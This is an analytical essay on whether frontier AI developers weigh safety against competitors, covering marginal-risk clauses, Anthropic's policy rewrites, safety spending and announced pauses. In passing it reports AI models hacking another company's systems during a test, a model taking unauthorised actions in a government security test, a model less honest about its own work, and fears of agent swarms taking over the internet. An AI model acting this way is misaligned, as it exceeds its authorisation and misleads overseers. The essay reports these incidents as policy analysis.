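Regulators set minimum standards for workplaces, aircraft and car exhausts. Frontier AI developers have few legal limits as specific as an emissions standard, and even a specific standard can fail. New York inspected every emissions-testing station at least once in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, yet competition still made stations more lenient. An outside company that tests AI models could also be tempted to be lenient if developers can switch testers after a bad result.

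There are also reasons to expect more caution in AI. A catastrophe could destroy the developer that caused it, much as a crash could bankrupt a struggling airline, and it could also bring down the developer's competitors. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates plants so that each utility's managers can see how they compare on safety. But most of those utilities had local monopolies and lost no customers by being careful.

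The finding about which companies take shortcuts may transfer best to AI. A company either meets a release date or misses it, as with an earnings forecast, and it either beats a rival's score on a public test or doesn't. If AI developers behave like the companies in Caskey and Ozel's data, those most likely to cut safety work are the ones that could just meet a deadline or just overtake a rival by doing so. A developer six months behind would gain little from saving two weeks, but the model with a kink and no jump predicts that it would cut at least as much as a developer close to its target.

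## Written safety policies that refer to competitors

Outsiders can't watch AI developers make safety decisions, but they can read the safety frameworks that many frontier developers have published. A framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards it plans to use when a model has them. Several frameworks let the company take its competitors' safeguards into account. These provisions are direct evidence that some developers planned to compare themselves with rivals on safety, but not evidence of their reasons.

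### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline, while absolute risk is the total. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes several baselines a developer can use: a world without AI models, human performance on the same tasks, the models available in some earlier year, the developer's own previous model or a competitor's model.

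The choice of baseline can decide whether a model looks acceptable. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious biological attack would be 0.5% without any AI, 0.8% with the models of 2023 and 2.0% with the models competitors now offer. A new model with weak safeguards would raise it to 2.1%. (These numbers are invented.)

| Baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|
| No AI models | 1.6 percentage points |
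| Models of 2023 | 1.3 percentage points |
| Competitors' current models | 0.1 percentage points |

A company that tolerates an increase of half a point would hold the model back under either of the older baselines and release it under the current one. The competitor baseline also rises whenever a rival releases something more dangerous, so a risk that was unacceptable last year can become acceptable even if it hasn't fallen.

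Other industries use marginal risk too, but seldom in this way. European transport regulators have a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The nearest parallel they give is biosecurity research, where another laboratory working on a virus that others already hold may add little risk, though those laboratories work under strict regulation.

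### Six frameworks in October 2025

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors.

| Company | What it compares | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether another developer has passed, or will soon pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | The safeguards Anthropic requires of itself |
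| OpenAI | Whether another developer has a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires of itself |
| Google DeepMind | Whether public models with similar capabilities have weaker security | Its recommended level of security |
| Meta | Whether a catastrophe could happen without this particular model | Whether the model counts as a critical risk |
| Microsoft | How much the model adds to available tools, including models anyone can download | The risk level it assigns to the model |
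| Amazon | How much the model adds to public research and existing tools | Whether the model crosses a danger threshold |

Six is a generous count, because Meta, Microsoft and Amazon ask whether a model would give an attacker something new, which a company could ask without considering its competitors. Amazon's example of an existing tool is internet search. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied their safeguards to how well other developers protect their models.

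OpenAI had no such clause in its first framework, from 2023, and added one in April 2025. It could lower its safeguards in an area of dangerous capability, but only if it:

- rigorously confirmed that another developer had a system with high or critical capability in that area and no comparable safeguards
- judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledged the change publicly
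- kept its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shared information to support that claim.

The last condition sets a minimum, but it falls if the rival's standards fall, and OpenAI did not say how far above that minimum it would stay. The clause also applies only to reductions in safety, so it does not oblige OpenAI to improve when a rival does. In the worked model, by contrast, a loss-averse developer copies a rival's increase in safety as well as a cut.

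Google DeepMind has changed how its safety framework refers to competitors. The 2024 version did not mention competitors' models as a baseline. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether organisations across the field adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September 2025 but kept the reasoning that some measures protect society only if all relevant organisations take them. A narrower condition remained, under which the company might adjust its security if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

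All this wording dates from October 2025, and companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic has issued five versions of its own since then.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The exception for competitors was very narrow. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was close to causing a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it, but only in consultation with governments.

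In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. The clause remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), which opens by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

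Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect in February, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises, whatever its rivals do, to keep its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, such as filters that block dangerous requests. It now recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, but says it cannot commit to doing so alone.

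Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new policy reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors had nothing similar. It now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The reversal matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing. Suppose a rival is about to reach a danger threshold and outsiders can't tell how good its safeguards are. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic would keep its strong safeguards because it had no grounds to lower them, whereas under version 3.0 it would keep weaker ones because it has no evidence that would oblige it to strengthen them.

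Anthropic also added rules for decisions that rest on marginal risk. If it concludes that AI developers are together imposing a high absolute risk, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors' and how much the comparison affected the decision. It must also set out the benefits of going ahead and what it did to encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the decision needs the agreement of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the directors, in addition to approval by the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

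In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, even when the policy doesn't require it. Anthropic (2026) described this as clarifying what was already true. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It did not change the commitments about competitors.

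### When Anthropic has committed to delay

Those commitments are in Appendix A, which covers three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic in the lead.** It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
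| **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it has done so |
| **A competitor has a better safeguard.** Strong evidence shows that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

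When Anthropic is in the lead, its promise to delay holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The policy doesn't say how large a significant lead is, but suppose Anthropic sets the minimum at two months, leads by five months and needs four months to finish its safety work. After three months of delay, its lead would be down to two months and the commitment would be about to lapse, with a month of safety work left. Anthropic could choose to finish that work, but it has not promised to.

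The appendix contains no promise to delay when several developers are close together and at least one is careless or secretive, which may be the most common case. Amodei has said that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a long lead. It will also struggle to gather strong evidence about every competitor's safeguards. In such cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

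It is also unclear whether the promises to delay apply yet, because both depend on a model being "highly capable". Anthropic defines this as crossing its threshold for automated AI research. A model could cross it by replacing all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost. The company would also consider the threshold met if it saw AI progress double in speed, or expected it to, probably because AI was doing the research.

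Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. If Anthropic expects a highly capable model imminently and no competitor is close, the commitment for a company in the lead could already apply.

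### Problems with a rival as the baseline

GovAI's researchers accept marginal risk as a sensible idea in general, but they object to using a competitor as the baseline. A company that does so must correctly make three difficult judgements, namely that the competitor's model is dangerous enough to matter, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

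Companies find even their own models hard to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. A competitor's safeguards are harder to judge, since developers keep some of them secret and others cannot be seen in a model's behavior. Williams and colleagues add that a company may overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitors', and that competitive pressure could worsen this bias.

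Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed from the published version most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. The evidence concerned the pace of research rather than safeguards, but a rival would have needed it to judge how far ahead Anthropic is.

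Whether total risk stays the same depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, the argument works if attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker may use the best-known model, or combine two models with different strengths.

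For accidents, such as harmful health advice, the number of people exposed matters. If a second company lowers its safeguards, its own users are exposed too. Loss of control is similar. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, almost double the chance for one model. If a company relaxed its safeguards to match a rival's 1% chance, raising its own from 0.1%, the combined chance would rise from about 1.1% to 1.99%, which is hard to call a small increase.

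Safety standards could also fall even if every company judged its own effect correctly. They could drop suddenly if one careless developer set the baseline for everyone, or they could slip gradually. If six companies in turn each made a change that raised total risk by 5%, and each considered that small, total risk would end up 34% higher. OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than the other developer would slow the sudden drop but not necessarily the gradual decline.

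Companies also have business reasons for restraint. A company that installs a safeguard and later removes it because a rival has none can hardly argue in court that the danger was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare this with the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, any two of which would have been enough to make him ill. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would not have prevented the illness, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

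### The dispute over version 3.0

Version 3.0 acknowledges some of these difficulties. Anthropic writes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its judgement. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. The requirement for board approval makes it harder for managers to use marginal risk as an excuse. But competitors are no easier to observe, and Anthropic mostly assesses itself. The policy guarantees outside review of a risk report only when the report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has heavily redacted the public version.

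Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defends the change on other grounds. According to Williams and Freund, one justification for the rewrite is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky also thinks that sufficient regulation is unlikely and that the strongest security standards are not currently achievable. He expects a long period in which developers can neither show that their models are safe nor convince the world that they are dangerous, and he doubts that one company's pause during that period would persuade others to follow.

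The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. He notes that the 2024 clause let Anthropic respond to a careless rival that had reached a threshold or was about to, whereas the new policy lets Anthropic cross a threshold first. The phrase "collective action" can obscure this difference. He expects the existence of worse companies to become "a basically universal excuse" for going ahead, but says he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at real cost.

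Mowshowitz also quotes Oliver Habryka, another critic, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka still thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he thinks the company should be held to account for having made the promise. Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by now. He said the new commitments still carry some weight, particularly the transparency commitments that involve outside parties.

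Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more favourable. They think Anthropic had three options: keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and then use the exception for competitors, or drop it openly. They prefer the third, partly because using the exception would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its contribution to risk was small even when it wasn't. They still worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without publishing reports like Anthropic's new ones. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. In November 2026 Amodei did propose legislation, including speed limits on AI development.

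The critics and defenders disagree more about the purpose of a promise than about the facts. Both doubt that Anthropic would have kept its old promise if that meant a long pause while competitors went ahead.

### Concern about total risk or dislike of falling behind?

Companies say these clauses respond to a collective action problem, but Anthropic has made two different arguments about that problem. In 2024 it said that its own restraint achieves little if a careless rival has already created the danger. In 2026 it said that restraint could do harm, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. A developer that cared only about total risk could accept either argument without being loss averse.

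Yet a developer that uses its rival's capability as a reference point would also want rules that depend on its lead. Ordinary competition leads to such rules too. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader chooses more safety the further ahead it is. Anthropic's promise to delay only while it is well ahead therefore fits all three explanations.

Anthropic says it would delay to match competitors with strong safety measures, and it makes no exception for a delay that would leave it behind them. A company averse to falling behind on capability would not choose this policy. The policy fits a collective-action explanation, since restraint works when everyone takes part, but it would also suit a company averse to being less safe than its rivals. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully also points towards collective action, because a company that only wanted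 to keep up would not need it.

Other phrases fit a rival benchmark or ordinary competition better. A "significant lead" measures position rather than danger. If a careful competitor catches up but Anthropic can't verify how careful it is, the promise to delay lapses, even though continued restraint might still reduce total risk. Anthropic's refusal to promise a delay when a competitor has a better safeguard fits these explanations too. For accidents and loss of control, a better safeguard at Anthropic would make the world safer whatever anyone else did. A company that minded falling behind on safety more than falling behind on speed would wait for the safeguard, although a company could also decline to wait because the delay's drawbacks outweighed the safeguard's benefits.

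The 2024 clause was also broader than its justification. The claim that Anthropic would add little risk is most plausible when applied to misuse by attackers who can switch between models, but the clause covered every danger threshold in the policy. A company guided only by total risk might have limited the clause to misuse. Its breadth could be due to careless drafting as easily as to a wish to keep up with rivals.

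Changing the starting point could also affect a loss-averse company. If managers treat their published safeguards as the reference point, releasing a model without them counts as a loss. Version 3.0 sets a lower standard, so the same release no longer falls short of it. Williams and Freund see a similar effect on reputation. In their view, breaking a promise to pause would have attracted heavy scrutiny, while a report that admits high risk but justifies the release would attract less. But a company has business reasons to protect its reputation, so this effect doesn't require loss aversion either.

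Policy text cannot settle the question, partly because companies also write it for regulators, customers and staff, which gives them reason to offer a public-spirited explanation whatever their motive. GovAI's researchers suspect that companies also worry about being at a competitive disadvantage, but they found no framework in which a company says so. A public-spirited explanation can also be sincere. Amodei argues that Anthropic has more influence in moving other companies towards better practices when it leads, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. An executive who believes this could write the same clause about keeping a lead as one who simply can't bear to be second.

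How companies use the clauses would be more revealing. If a developer cited a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to relax its own protection against accidents, concern about total risk would not explain this well, because the rival's carelessness doesn't make the developer's own accidents less likely. A costly delay that no clause required would be evidence against a strong aversion to falling behind. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) attributes the delay to the need for stronger safeguards. This may be such a case, depending on how far ahead Anthropic thought it was.

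## Safety budgets, release dates and pauses at AI developers

The money, staff and time a company devotes to safety are better evidence of its priorities than its written policies, because those resources can't be used for anything else. Developers disclose very little about how much money they spend on safety. They disclose more about time, because customers notice when a model is late.

### What developers disclose about spending

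In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this work over four years. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

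In August 2024 Sam Altman restated the pledge as a commitment to give at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This is easier to meet because "safety efforts" can include the filters and abuse monitoring that any consumer chatbot needs. OpenAI is not known to have published figures that would let outsiders check either version.

The original pledge would also have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's computing power. If it meant a fifth of the chips the company had in July 2023, and computing power then tripled every year (an invented rate), the team's share would have been less than 7% after one year and about 2% after two.

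Anthropic has disclosed numbers of people instead. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April 2026. In November Amodei said that dozens of technical staff had since moved indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan reported that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were about to follow from the teams that build the models. Moving people who would otherwise have worked on pretraining or reinforcement learning does sacrifice capability. But the groups may overlap, and nobody can calculate their share of the research staff without knowing its total size. In his September essay, Amodei claimed only that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks.

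One outside estimate of the cost of safety testing, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, starts from the budgets of two nonprofits that run similar tests: METR, with perhaps $5 million a year, and Apollo Research, with perhaps $15 million. The post allows $25 million for a company to do the same work. Training a model like GPT-6 might cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add 0.1% at most. People who work at AI labs suggested that the true figure was nearer 1%, because most of the cost lies in complexity, staff and delay. The tenfold difference suggests that a budget line for testing would leave out most of the cost. But the 1% is a rough figure from private conversations, and it excludes safety research. Unsourced percentages for a developer's entire safety budget also circulate, and they deserve no weight.

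None of these disclosures compares the developer's spending with a rival's. OpenAI measured its pledge relative to its own computing power, and Anthropic described changes from its own earlier staffing. This is only mild evidence that developers don't judge their safety spending against their rivals', because a developer that has to guess its rival's budget could hardly publish a comparison.

### Six decisions about speed

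| Date | Decision | Position relative to rivals | Stated reason | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to March 2023 | Anthropic holds back its first Claude model for about six months | Arguably ahead, then behind ChatGPT | Doubts about safety, reluctance to start a race | Commercial, by Amodei's account, with no figure |
| April 2025 (reported) | OpenAI gives testers days instead of months | In a close contest | More efficient tests | Less time to find dangerous abilities |
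| December 2025 | OpenAI declares a "code red" | Behind Google's newest model on many tests | Improving ChatGPT | Delays to other products |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, Anthropic for several | Close to each other | AI agents had acted outside their tests | Training time |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | Less honest and less restrained than its predecessor | An upgrade two to seven weeks late |
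| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic announces a delay to its next model's training | Close to OpenAI | A higher standard of alignment and security | At least six weeks |

Amodei described the first case in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic had a version of Claude shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but didn't release it. He said the company was unsure whether the model was safe and whether it wanted to "kick off a race". No rival had a popular chatbot then, so waiting meant forgoing a gain, which loss aversion doesn't magnify. Once ChatGPT was out, waiting meant staying behind, and Anthropic still waited until March 2023. This is weak evidence against a strong aversion to being behind, although the company may have needed those months to build a product. Amodei also told the story years later, in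 answer to a question about whether Anthropic's mission was just marketing.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous abilities. A person who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months. People familiar with the testing blamed competition, while OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. The same month, OpenAI added the clause about competitors' safeguards to its safety framework. Any theory of a close race predicts shorter tests, so to learn anything about loss aversion, a researcher would need to know how test length changed as OpenAI gained and lost ground.

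The "code red" at OpenAI is the clearest case of a developer reacting to a rival's advance. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many public tests. Altman then told staff in a memo, reported by The Wall Street Journal and The Information, to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks. The projects he postponed were commercial ones, including advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. There is no sign in these accounts that OpenAI cut its safety budget.

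Google had declared a code red of its own in December 2022, after ChatGPT appeared. Companies don't seem to declare emergencies when they pull ahead, which fits loss aversion. But a company that may be losing customers also has more to fix than one that is gaining them.

OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026 after several of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic later disclosed its own pause, which followed two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a security test by a British government institute. Nolan thought the two companies appeared to be competing to show which was more attuned to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. A company that hated to look less safe than its rival might well copy a pause. But the similar incidents at both companies could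 also explain two pauses so close together. So could "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed by more than 1,100 employees of leading developers, which asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary.

OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra against its own earlier models. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was more capable than earlier ones but had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests that OpenAI also applied an absolute standard. Nobody at OpenAI is reported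 to have mentioned a competitor's safety record.

The cancellation seems to have delayed OpenAI by a few weeks. It had planned an October launch, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) dates the next Astra model to 17 November. OpenAI already expected its future models to be more capable, so it lost less by abandoning the cancelled one.

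The cancellation still came at a bad time for OpenAI. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the news came a day before the company held its annual developer conference and joined other companies in signing a safety accord at the White House. Releasing a model that its own researchers considered unreliable would have been embarrassing that week, whatever rivals were doing.

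### Amodei's two essays on pacing

Anthropic's position on slowing down changed over 2026. On 5 June it published a paper calling for frontier developers to slow down together, but did not pause on its own. Four days later it released Claude Fable 5, which was briefly the clear leader among publicly available models, according to a timeline by The Next Web.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

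His plan had three steps. In September, Anthropic committed by itself to the first, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have and would slow the company little. For limits on speed, which would slow it more, Anthropic sought coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then between governments. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

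By the end of November, Anthropic had slowed down alone. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text, from November to January. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei measures the delay against other companies. He calls six weeks "very substantial" given how close together US developers are, and adds that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be half of a three-month gap between American companies, or 12% to 23% of the lead over China. This is at least the scale a developer would use if it judged delays against its rivals' progress.

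But an ordinary competitor would use the same scale, since it loses customers when it falls behind. Amodei also had a reason to pick a measure that made the sacrifice look large. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) instead measured how much the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Using a model from the AI Futures Project, where he works, he estimated a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues while pretraining waits. That research should also make a model that starts training in January better than one that started in November, so Anthropic may fall behind its rivals by less than six weeks.

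Anthropic's stated reason for the delay was that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had. This reason is unrelated to rivals and is how a company with an absolute safety standard would reason. Acting alone is also evidence against strong loss aversion, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much the company valued the safety work. Suppose Anthropic was level with its rival. If it valued the work at 8, in the units used earlier for a six-week delay, its decision would rule out a λ above about 1.65. If it valued the work at 12, its decision would be consistent even with a λ of 2.25.

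RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gave a reason for Anthropic to watch its rivals that doesn't involve loss aversion. Suppose Amodei thinks powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance if someone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, the overall chance is 70%. A delay that cuts its chance of being first to 40% lowers the overall chance to 68%, unless the extra time makes its own AI safer. To keep the overall chance at 70%, the delay would have to raise the 80% to 85%. A company that reasoned this way would accept short delays that made its AI much safer and refuse long ones that made it only slightly safer. It would also want everyone to slow down together, because then its chance of being first would not fall.

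### Other explanations for the November delay

Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Nolan mentions rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This doesn't contradict Amodei, because finding a weakness is not a security incident. But a company whose models can find such weaknesses has an obvious reason to make those models harder to steal, and tighter security was one of the two purposes of the delay.

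Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that control of Congress was about to change and calls for restrictions on AI were growing. In June the US government had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. A company that expects regulation can gain by showing that it already follows the rules it prefers. Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as showing that it believed in his principles for legislation.

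**Publicity.** Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters that day. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The delay gave Anthropic an answer to these critics, and its shares rose about 7% on the news, though one morning's price is weak evidence because other news also moves shares.

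If Anthropic had been far ahead, the delay would have reduced a gain, and Appendix A of its policy might have required the delay. But Anthropic had no such lead among released models. OpenAI had just launched GPT-6.2 Astra and said it beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. (Fable's score excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.) Anthropic may have been ahead with unreleased models, but outsiders can't tell.

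RogerDearnaley also observed that OpenAI had lost about as much time in the autumn because of its own safety problems. If Anthropic uses OpenAI's current position as its benchmark, that benchmark slipped by a few weeks when OpenAI scrapped its model. A delay of similar length at Anthropic would then leave the gap between the two companies roughly what it would have been without either delay. An ordinary competitor would also have less to lose from a delay after a rival's setback.

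Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Both points are reasonable, and outsiders can't tell how much of the six weeks was extra without seeing Anthropic's earlier schedule.

Amodei said Anthropic might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. That choice could reveal more than the original decision to delay. Suppose a rival releases a much stronger model in December. If Anthropic then extends the delay because its security work is unfinished, it would look more likely that the company judges safety against an absolute standard. If it starts training with the work unfinished, something other than that standard drove the decision, though the start date alone would not show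 whether managers feared losing revenue or disliked being behind.

### Proposals to slow everyone down

The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, explained that a delay by one company is expensive because a developer recovers much of its training costs in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. If that period lasts four months and rivals keep their release dates, a six-week delay removes about a third of it. If everybody waits six weeks, the period starts later but lasts just as long. An ordinary competitor therefore has good reason to prefer a joint delay, and the worked model showed that a loss-averse one does too.

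In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a more general pacing rule. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. During it, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself. Lifland's model gives these median delays, with wide uncertainty, if the rule applies throughout the period of fastest progress:

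| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Even the short version does far more than delaying one training run, because it holds back the research that leads to the next model. Lifland would go further and cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

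Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to models that "advance the frontier". A law with the same wording would delay the leading company but not those catching up, so leads would tend to shrink. A leader without loss aversion would object because its lead earns money. A loss-averse leader that compares itself with its rival's current position would object no more strongly, since it would be giving up only part of a gain. But a loss-averse leader that had come to think of its lead as normal would oppose the rule more strongly than its profits justified.

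The pacing rule would block developers from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. If a regulator held back one company's model while a rival's went ahead, the first company could catch up only by fixing its safety problems. An ordinary competitor would spend more on safety to get its model released, and a company that hated being behind would spend even more. Loss aversion on capability, which otherwise discourages safety spending, would therefore encourage it under this rule, unless persuading the regulator cost less than fixing the model.

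The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is much less demanding. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

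Gan's race model suggests that an accord without a speed limit gives ordinary competitors little reason to slow down. Such an accord could matter more to developers that compare themselves on safety, but only if auditors published results that showed each company where it stood.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a different proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The Next Web reported it in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

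Under such limits, a developer could still race to the next limit, but getting there early would not let it go further. This lowers the reward for speed for an ordinary competitor, because its lead lasts only until others reach the same limit. A loss-averse developer gets an extra benefit, because no rival can leave it behind once it reaches the limit. The first company to prove its safeguards may then go past the limit, and the others have to catch up on safety, as under Amodei's pacing rule.

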